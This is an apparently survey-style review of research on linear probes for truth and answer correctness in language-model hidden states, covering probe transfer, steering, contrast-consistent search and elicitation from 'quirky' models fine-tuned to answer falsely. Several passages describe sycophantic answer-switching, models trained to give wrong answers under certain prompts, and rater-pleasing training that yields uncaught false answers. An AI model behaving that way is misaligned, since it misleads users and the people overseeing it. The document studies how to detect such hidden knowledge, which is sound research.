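Calling two directions "the same feature" could mean that they point the same way, carry the same information, play the same role in the model, or respond to the same property, and each meaning suggests a different test.

The angle between the directions is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers usually report its cosine:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if a and b point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is low but much larger than expected by chance. A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the probes are unrelated, because hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. A probe's weights on the low-variance directions change the angle without changing the scores much.

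Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still give almost the same scores. Suppose a hidden state has two independent components, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have the weights a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). The cosine between the weights is zero, but the first component dominates both scores, so the correlation between the scores is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98. These probes would transfer to each other's data almost perfectly. Truth can also be readable along several directions at once. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a second truth probe constrained to be orthogonal to the first, and the second probe still classified answers better than chance.

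Researchers want probes that transfer between tasks, but a probe can transfer well because the tasks share a confound. True statements and right answers both tend to concern familiar subjects and to sound plausible, so a probe that detects familiarity could transfer in both directions without detecting truth. In Lu's experiments, the direction that transferred from mathematics to films was the one for the model's own verdict. Another possible confound is whether a text is an answer at all. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports finding this confound in a standard method for computing such directions. Poor transfer is also ambiguous, because a probe combines every feature that separates its training examples, and one of those features may go with the opposite label in other data and cancel the rest.

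A third option is to push the model's hidden states along a truth direction found from statements. If truth and correctness are the same feature, this should also make the model's own answers more accurate. But a model may not use a signal that a probe can read. Many disturbances also lower accuracy, so improving both the model's judgments of statements and its answers would be more convincing than damaging both. Miglani and colleagues made a model's code worse by steering against a correctness direction but did not reliably improve it by steering the other way.

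The most direct way to test what the probes respond to is to use texts that are true but not correct answers, or the reverse. For example, a truth probe should give a high score to a true sentence that fails to answer the question, and a correctness probe should give it a low one. However, such texts are unusual. Agreement between the two probes also does not show that either detects truth, because both could give high scores to wrong answers that the model endorses.

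### Truth directions in statements

Marks and Tegmark popularized the idea of a truth direction in 2023. They reported that a linear probe trained on one set of simple statements often worked on another, for example when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations. A sceptic could object that the probe had learned patterns in the wording.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this objection by training classifiers on short runs of characters and words in the statements, without any hidden states. On two sets of number comparisons, the text alone gave 97–99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on those sets shows very little. Transfer between sets was different. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons got 49% of the translations right, which is chance, while the published probes got 97%. The probes therefore closed most of the gap between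 the text classifier and a perfect score:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

This rules out shared wording, but a probe might still detect only that two things go together, like Paris and France. Negation helps to test for this, because "Paris is not in France" is false although the two names still go together. Garg also tested probes trained on city statements and their negations on negated translations. The probes were 96–99% accurate, compared with 50% for the text classifier. For simple statements, then, the models' hidden states seem to carry information about truth beyond wording and association.

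Probes trained only on affirmative statements do worse on negated ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but they set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

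### Facts and computed results

The statements in these early studies could mostly be checked by recalling one fact, but an answer to a mathematics problem usually has to be worked out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) wrote nine sets of statements that take an increasing number of steps to check.

| Task | Example of a true or false claim | What it takes to check it |
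|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France | One fact |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | One fact and a negation |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of two listed cities are in France | Two facts, or a count |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | A count over five cities |
| F5 | Of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Two counts over six cities |
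| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | One operation |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Two operations |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Three operations |

The result in each false equation was off by 1 to 10, so it was not obviously absurd. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using the hidden state at the end of the statement. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

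For F0 to F3, probes were almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For the longer counts and for arithmetic, they could detect truth only in later layers. This makes sense if the model has to compute the result before its hidden states can reflect whether the statement is true. F3 looks like a counting task but behaved like the simple facts, presumably because a model can check two cities separately without counting.

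A high score in an early layer can be misleading. The probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect from layer 4, but on the negated statements of F1 its AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning it rated almost every true statement below every false one. Poulis and colleagues trace this to two directions, one that reverses when a statement contains "not" and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the stable one 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and in later layers the stable one explained more. Bao and colleagues probed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so their choice of layer may have contributed to their probes' failure on two topics.

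As statements involved more steps, their truth became harder to detect and probes transferred less well. At layer 25, a probe trained on F4 scored 0.82 on new F4 statements, but a probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on them. Even a list of three cities weakened the signal. True and false equations separated clearly only when they contained a single operation. A probe trained on A1 did much worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and one trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3.

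Poulis and colleagues conclude that difficulty limits how far truth directions generalise, but they did not measure whether the models could tell which statements were true. If a model cannot do three operations while reading one line, its hidden states contain no result to compare with the 13, and a poor score reflects a lack of ability rather than a second kind of truth. The F4 result is better evidence, because a probe found a fairly strong signal there that the F3 probe missed. The researchers note that longer statements could also explain some of the decline.

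We can infer little from the weak results on A3 about written solutions, in which a model writes down its intermediate results. To check the final line, it may only need to divide 52 by 4, which is closer to A1.

The researchers then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer" after it. This changed the directions a lot. For the simple facts, the direction with the question was almost at right angles to the direction without it, while different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved. With the question, the average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for a probe trained on A1. A probe trained on A2 transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

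So facts and simple sums appear to share a direction most clearly when the model has to judge them. This direction could represent truth, or it could represent the verdict the model is about to give, since the next token is a reply to the question. The verdict rarely differs from the truth on statements this easy.

### General and specific directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's hidden states contain some directions that mark truth in almost every domain, some that do so in a single domain, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five types of statement: definitions ("a triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical conduct.

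Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but failed on two other tests, with AUROCs of around 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then answered it again after a user presented as an expert stated a preferred option. The researchers counted the model's answer as a lie if it switched to the user's option. In the other test, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted a true statement as a lie because it broke the instruction.

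These failures are less relevant to correctness than they may seem. A model that switches to the user's answer may switch to the right one, so the label records whether the answer changed, not whether it was wrong. In the dishonesty test, the labels are inversely related to truth by design, which helps explain why a probe trained on it scored only 0.28 on ordinary statements.

The paper's most useful contribution here is a better way to compare directions. Instead of the ordinary cosine it uses

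cos_Σ(a, b) = a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the hidden states on the test data. This gives more weight to directions along which the hidden states vary. For the two probes in the example above, it gives 0.98 instead of 0. Ying and colleagues compared it with the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another. The adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, and the ordinary cosine for 56%.

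The 98% fit is weaker evidence about how models represent truth than it seems, because much of it follows from the formula. The adjusted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect on it, so any probe whose scores closely match must also do well. Computing the adjusted cosine also requires labelled examples from the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on questions that nobody can check. The adjusted cosine does show that ordinary angles exaggerate how separate the directions are. The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100.

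To find general directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another, and repeated the process. The first probe was 85% accurate on logical statements and up to 100% accurate in other domains. After removing the shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but barely better than chance in the others.

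This shows that general probes exist, but it doesn't establish that the model has a general truth feature. Suppose the model represents truth along a different axis in each of three domains. A probe that weights all three axes equally would work in every domain, even though the domains share no truth axis. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of this kind.

Their steering experiment supports the same conclusion. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the right answer and to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. But both effects were small and almost vanished when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. The test also favoured directions from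 factual statements, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one.

### When a direction reverses

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing answer correctness by probing answers to questions, but they took those answers from datasets rather than from the models. They studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, their probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 when trained and tested on different questions.

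Most of that performance disappeared on other datasets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on science questions, commonsense questions and fact-checking claims. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The absolute cosine similarity between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08.

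The two directions appear to be related despite a cosine of only 0.08. An unrelated direction should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but the AUROC here is 0.18, which would become 0.82 if the scores were reversed. Something in the hidden states therefore separates right answers from wrong ones in both datasets, but in opposite ways. It might be style, such as how cautious or detailed an answer is. Length alone is unlikely to explain it, since length predicted correctness on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of just 0.54. Cho and colleagues interpret the reversal as a correctness signal that points in a different direction, but the score of 0.99 on HaluEval could also mean that its false answers are easy to spot for some other reason.

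Training on several datasets at once recovered much of the lost performance. The next table compares probes trained only on TruthfulQA with probes trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. AUROCs are averaged over the science, common-sense and claim-checking sets.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
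| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |

This is stronger evidence for a shared feature than the general probes of Ying and colleagues, because the probe was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A sum of unrelated directions would not help on a new domain. But the averages leave out HaluEval, so they don't show that joint training fixes the most extreme reversal. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern earlier. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA beat the model's own verdict by nearly 20 percentage points on that dataset but trailed it by about 10 on others, while training on many different datasets improved transfer.

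Cho and colleagues also steered Qwen2-7B as it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions that they had not used to fit the direction. Steering towards correctness lowered the share of wrong answers from 56% to 52%, and steering away from it raised the share to 61%. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. A direction found from supplied answers can therefore affect whether a model's own answers are right, at least within one dataset. Since TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, steering towards correctness may work partly by making the model more sceptical of common beliefs.

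### From statements to a model's own answers

Bao and colleagues ran the closest available test of the main question. They trained a probe on simple true and false statements and applied it, unchanged, to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written to TriviaQA questions. Of these answers, 55% were right. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were right. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

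The probe saw no questions during training, so some of what it learned from statements clearly carries over. However, the test pooled different questions, so familiarity with the subject could explain the result. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would help settle this, and the 20 answers sampled per question already provide the data.

A second result is stronger evidence for a shared feature. On MMLU, the probes trained on statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU answers. However, those answers were options supplied with the questions, not answers the model generated. The researchers had also chosen the layer for its ability to separate true statements from false ones, which may have put the MMLU probes at a disadvantage.

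Transfer also depends on where in a text the falsehood appears. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with the model lying, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. A mathematical solution is more like the longer conversations, because an error in the third line may be thousands of tokens from the end.

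In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M. R. Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for true-or-false judgements also work on the answer itself. They took TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and added the word "True" or "False" after each. The probes had to predict whether the added word was the right label for the answer. The examples were balanced so that neither the answer nor the added word was enough on its own to predict this. They then applied the same probes at the end of the answer, with no word added.

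The best probe had an AUROC of 0.70 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.56 for Llama-3.2-3B, and no probe did significantly better than chance for Qwen2.5-3B. The poor results for Llama and Qwen may be evidence against a shared feature in those models, but they have another possible explanation. The researchers raise the possibility that a non-linear probe uses the answer's correctness and the added word as separate signals and tests whether they match. Such a probe could fail when there is no added word to compare, even if the signal for correctness were still there.

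### Mathematics apart from facts

Experiments that train probes on a model's own answers to several kinds of question are more pessimistic about mathematics. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, did this for seven datasets, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but not between those sets and the ones on arithmetic, word problems or biology. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found weak transfer from mathematics to logic puzzles, and Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular.

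The paper's title overstates its findings. The paper calls directions near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5, which still allows a lot of overlap in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The cosine also correlated only moderately (0.59) with how well probes transferred, and Ying and colleagues attribute this to the cosine measure itself.

Its other evidence doesn't depend on angles. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of the datasets together and tested them on the seventh, where they did considerably worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Choosing the best weighted sum of the six separate directions did not close the gap. Training on all seven datasets at once worked about as well as adding up the weights of seven separate probes, as one would expect if a joint probe were a sum of dataset-specific directions.

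This conflicts with Cho and colleagues' success with joint training. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, because Cho and colleagues held out only general-knowledge sets, while Azizian and colleagues held out mathematics, biology and reading comprehension. The source of the answers also differed, with one study using supplied answers and the other using the models' own. Neither study varied one of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

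Within arithmetic, correctness probes trained on isolated calculations can work well on longer solutions. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on simple sums and used them to find mistakes in the steps of GSM8K solutions, with an accuracy of up to 85%. The model did the calculations itself in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe trained to recognize true equations would also find these mistakes.

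### The missing experiment

Few, if any, published experiments appear to train a probe on true and false statements and then test it on a model's own mathematical solutions or programs. The reverse experiment, from solutions to statements, seems just as rare. Studies of truth and studies of correctness have mostly used different texts, so a probe's failure to transfer between them would be hard to interpret.

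A good experiment would keep the content fixed and change only whether it appears as an answer or a statement. Researchers could have a model answer each mathematics question several times and keep the questions that it answered both rightly and wrongly. They would then turn each final answer into a statement, such as "14 × 14 = 197". They would train one probe on the statements and test it on pairs of right and wrong answers to other questions, then train a second probe on answers and test it on statements. A probe trained and tested on answers would show how well hidden states predict correctness without this transfer, and a classifier given only the text would show how much of that accuracy is possible without hidden states.

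The false statements should include both random wrong numbers and mistakes the model is prone to make, because the random numbers are easier to reject. The researchers would also need enough of Lu's conflict cases, in which the model rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one.

For code, the statements could describe what a program does, for example that it returns 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. A probe trained on such statements would then have to predict whether the model's own programs pass their tests. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* already contains part of this design, because it uses the same candidate programs and labels for probes both when a model is shown the program to judge and when the program is replayed as the model's own output.

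If a single feature underlies truth and correctness, the statement probe should rank answers nearly as well as the answer probe, including in the conflict cases. If the two share only the model's confidence, the statement probe should do well overall but fail in the conflict cases. If they share nothing, each probe should work only on its own kind of text, no matter how many kinds of statement the training data include.

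### One feature, several, or a shared part

The evidence as a whole is hard to reconcile with a single truth feature. Such a feature explains why probes transfer so easily between simple statements about unrelated subjects, and partly to trivia answers. It doesn't explain why correctness probes for mathematics and factual recall transfer so poorly, unless most of those probes learned features that only correlate with correctness in their training data. That is possible, since several of the failures disappeared with more varied training, but Azizian and colleagues found that varied training did not help.

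The opposite view, that each task has its own feature, relies heavily on angles between directions, which are poor evidence. It also makes Cho and colleagues' results on unseen datasets hard to explain, because if the features were entirely separate, there would be no reason to expect a probe to work on a kind of question missing from its training data.

The results, particularly for facts, best fit the view that answer correctness and statement truth have a shared part as well as specific parts. This fit is only limited support for the view, which can explain almost any pattern of transfer by attributing successes to the shared part and failures to a specific one. A real test would require predicting which probes will transfer before anyone labels the new data, and the adjusted cosine can't do that.

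It is also unclear what the shared part represents. Lu cites earlier work that found a dimension common to subjective evaluations and agreement with factual claims, which suggests a general signal of agreement. The experiments by Poulis and colleagues are consistent with this, since the directions for facts and sums aligned more closely when the model had to give a verdict. A signal of agreement would transfer from statements to answers, and it would be accurate on both as often as the model's own judgments are.

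In mathematics, there is little evidence that the two features overlap even partly. True equations with one operation share a direction with simple facts, but no experiment described here connects that direction to the correctness of a long solution. A solution can also reach the right number through invalid steps, so its final statement is true but much of the text before it is false. A probe that averages over the whole solution could then disagree with one that reads only the last token, because the first could correctly detect the false steps and the second the true final statement.

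## What correctness probes could contribute to truth elicitation

Truth elicitation means trying to find out what a model takes to be true, including on questions whose answers people can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) explains why ordinary training may not produce a model that says what it takes to be true. A model trained to imitate people's writing also learns their mistakes, and one rewarded for answers people rate highly can learn to write false answers that the raters don't catch. Making the model more capable doesn't solve this, because the problem is what the training rewards.

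A probe trained on people's labels has the same fault, since it learns what the labellers believe. Researchers can avoid this by using no labels or by using verified labels, which come from a mechanical check. Correctness probes use verified labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers wrote out both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the hidden state at the end of each text. A linear probe turns the two hidden states into p_yes and p_no, the probabilities that each text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise

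loss = [p_yes − (1 − p_no)]² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

| p_yes | p_no | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
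| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could also reach zero loss by using only the last word and classifying every "Yes" as true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No". The loss still doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards fits equally well. The researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so the evaluation used a little information from the labels.

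Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, with the cutoff set so that each reply came up equally often. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and logistic regression.

Another test put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the hoped-for pattern, but the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the test reveals little about them.

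### Other features that satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the CCS loss isn't specific to truth. Suppose a researcher adds the word "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest. Let h be 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed", and take a probe with p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe ignores what the question asks. The same proof works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

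The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran the Banana and Shed experiment on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many CCS runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the last word repeated the word Alice used. Principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, made similar predictions to CCS, so the CCS loss seems to contribute little.

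Several features could pass the consistency test in a real application, because they take opposite values for a statement and its negation: truth, the model's own confident verdict, what most people would say, and what some character in the text believes. Burns has argued that a model will have only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Either way, researchers need something other than consistency to choose among them.

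### The case for verified labels

An argument for using correctness probes in truth elicitation has four premises:

1. Mechanical checks can label answers to problems that people cannot solve.
2. A probe trained on these labels finds a feature that tracks correctness on such problems.
3. The same feature marks truth on other kinds of question.
4. The probe still reads that feature reliably on questions nobody can check.

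The premise about mechanical checks is the safest. A computer can confirm the factors of a 200-digit number by multiplying them, even if no person could have found them. Labels like this are valuable because they can help distinguish a feature for truth from a feature for what people believe. The two features give the same answer when people are right, so researchers can tell them apart only on problems that people get wrong.

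*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a gender-prediction task on which the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. A probe trained on those labels would learn the labellers' rule, and no test of consistency would expose the mistake. Most correctness probes so far, however, were trained on school and competition mathematics, trivia and short programs. People can solve nearly all of these, so the labels do little to show whether a probe detects correctness or human opinion.

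Mechanical checks also have gaps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a digit-replacement task whose checker looks only at the last pair in the answer, so an answer with errors only in earlier pairs is still marked correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that even a complete check of the final answer can't distinguish a result the model derived from one it found by guessing and checking. A probe trained on such labels may learn to recognise whatever passes the check. At a deeper level, Farquhar and colleagues point out that no established procedure labels what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows. A verified label shows that an answer is right, but the model may have reached it by luck.

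The premise that training finds a feature for correctness has weaker support. Probes often predict correctness well, but question difficulty accounts for much of their success, and when correctness conflicted with the model's self-judgement, Lu's probes mostly matched the self-judgement. Training on right and wrong answers to the same question should help separate correctness from difficulty, and including many answers that the model misjudges should help separate it from self-judgement.

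Transfer is even weaker with mathematics. Azizian and colleagues found that correctness probes trained on mathematics work poorly on factual questions, and vice versa. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a surprising exception for statements. A probe trained on claims about which of two numbers is larger was used to judge sequences of computer commands. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87. This is the kind of transfer that the argument depends on, because a program can check number comparisons perfectly. But the AUROC was 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version, and the probe did not judge answers that the model had written in either case.

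### Models trained to answer falsely

Researchers can't test a probe on questions that nobody can check, so they imitate the situation. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to give right answers when the prompt mentions Alice and systematically wrong ones when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so for 37 + 15 the model should accept 52 in Alice's prompts and 62 in Bob's. They made 96 of these quirky models by fine-tuning each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks.

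Their hardest test trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. For addition, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. The probe thus had to cope with harder questions and with a model whose answers were no longer trustworthy. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gap recovered = (probe AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

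The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (0.53 on average), and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts (0.87 on average).

| Probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the hidden states for both possible answers | 75% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| CCS trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS trained on all questions | 15% |

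The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. When Mallen and colleagues changed only the name, not the difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap. The hidden states therefore contained much information about the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

CCS did much worse when it was trained on all the questions, including the hard ones that mattered. This is a serious weakness, because the main attraction of a method without labels is that it can train on those hard questions. CCS was also sensitive to wording. With varied prompt templates, CCS on Mistral 7B recovered none of the gap, while the best probe trained with labels still recovered 83%.

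The choice of layer mattered for probes trained on labels. In Alice's prompts, the model's answer is the right answer, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe learns to track. Probes on middle layers usually followed the right answer into Bob's prompts, but some probes on later layers followed what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. Correctness probes face the same ambiguity between a right answer and one that the model endorses. Xi and colleagues likewise found that layers near the output transferred less well.

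These results are encouraging, but elicitation may be harder in practice than in this experiment. Fine-tuning rewarded the models for right answers in Alice's prompts, which encouraged them to work out the truth. Training that only rewards pleasing people may not encourage this on questions where people are wrong. The easy and hard questions in each task also had the same format and subject. On two tasks, about capital cities and authors, the floor and the ceiling were too close together for the recovery measure to be informative. On the others, the best probe's recovery ranged from 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in to 40% for science questions, so even within one task a probe can miss most of what the model could reveal. *MechELK* (2026), a later framework for eliciting hidden knowledge, uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks.

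### Harder tests of elicitation

Canavan and colleagues built datasets with obstacles they expect in real use. Using Llama 3.1 models without chat training, they tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn only from easy questions.

One test measured how accurately the methods picked the correct one of two GSM8K solutions. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods classified political statements that had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Even with a prompt about correctness, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels.

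Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics, with 50% meaning that the opinion scores were just as spread out. This share was below 60% for every method, even though some separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8. A user who saw a confident score would therefore not know whether the model had an answer.

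Canavan and colleagues note that the mixture was unrealistic and that some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics. Their broader warning is harder to dismiss. People would use elicitation where they have no labels, so a method could fail there for a long time without anyone noticing.

### Showing that knowledge exists

A correctness probe can be useful without satisfying all four premises. The least demanding use is to show that a model has knowledge it does not express. Researchers can do this entirely on verified problems, so they need no assumptions about transfer. The probe must add predictive value beyond strong output-based scores when comparing answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues came close to showing this for facts, but they did not train their output scores on labelled answers.

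If a probe can pick out right answers that a model rarely gives, other elicitation methods, such as better prompts or further training, might get the model to give those answers more often. If the probe fails, the result is less informative, because the knowledge could be present in a form that the probe can't read.

### Choosing among candidate features

Verified labels may be more useful as a test than as training data. Suppose CCS or another search has found two candidate features, A and B, that agree on 95% of yes-or-no questions. If a researcher checks 200 random questions, A and B will disagree on only about 10. The other 190 labels can't help the researcher choose between A and B, because on each of those questions both features are right or both are wrong.

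Now suppose A is right on 70% of the disagreements. With 10 disagreements, A has an 85% chance of coming out ahead, a 10% chance of tying and a 5% chance of losing. The researcher can compare the probes far more reliably by running both on about 4,000 questions, which needs no labels, and then labeling only the 200 or so on which they differ, so that every label counts. A should be right on about 140 of those 200 and B on about 60, and the chance that B comes out ahead is negligible.

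The number of candidates matters less than the dispute between Burns and Farquhar suggests. A candidate that guesses at random has about a 1 in a million chance of matching 20 labels, so 20 labels could eliminate nearly all of 100,000 such candidates. Fitting thousands of weights, by comparison, takes hundreds or thousands of labels. Identifying truth among the candidates is hard because some of them closely track it. For example, a feature for what experts would say might be right on 99% of checkable questions, and separating it from truth requires questions that experts get wrong.

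Verified labels on problems beyond human ability could be most useful for distinguishing truth from expert opinion. Experts' answers match the truth on school mathematics, but a person's guess about a long computation or a program with a subtle bug may be wrong when a mechanical check gives the right answer. A researcher could also look for cases where the verified label conflicts with the model's own verdict, as Lu did.

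Canavan and colleagues ran something close to this test. They took 128 or 256 random directions, or the same number of principal components, and measured each one's AUROC on number comparisons. They then combined the directions, weighting each in proportion to e^(AUROC / 0.1), so a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. Combining directions helped in some tests but didn't reliably overcome any of the obstacles. On the political statements, for example, only combinations of principal components matched factual correctness better than they matched political leaning.

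One likely reason is that number comparisons are poorly suited to revealing disagreements between candidate directions. A direction that mixes truth with political leaning can rank the comparisons perfectly, because they don't differ in political content. The experiment used easy labels to weight the candidates, but it did not test the more promising approach of seeking out examples on which the candidates conflict.

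Choosing between features by disagreement can find the right one only if it is among the candidates. If A wins 140 to 60, it is better than B, but it still gets 60 questions wrong and may not be a feature for truth either. And no number of verified labels will separate two features that agree on everything a machine can check and differ only on, say, history or ethics.

### Reading truth directly

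The most ambitious use is to apply a correctness probe to a question that nobody can check and take its score as the answer. This requires every premise to hold, and the probe's calibration must also carry over to such questions, or a score of 0.9 will have no clear meaning. Current evidence doesn't support this use for mathematics or code, and supports it only partly for simple facts.

A probe could still help as a second opinion. Mallen and colleagues point out that an elicitation method need not be more accurate than people or the model's output, as long as it makes different mistakes. If people and a probe are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those. This gain in accuracy comes entirely from the independence of their errors. A probe that has learned popular opinion will be wrong on the same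 questions as the people it is supposed to correct, so their agreement will only add false confidence.

### What a model does not represent

A probe cannot recover knowledge that a model lacks, including conclusions the model could reach but hasn't yet. If a claim takes thousands of tokens of reasoning to settle, the hidden state at the end of the sentence that states it may contain no sign of whether it is true. The probe would then have to read the model's hidden states after the model has reasoned about the claim.

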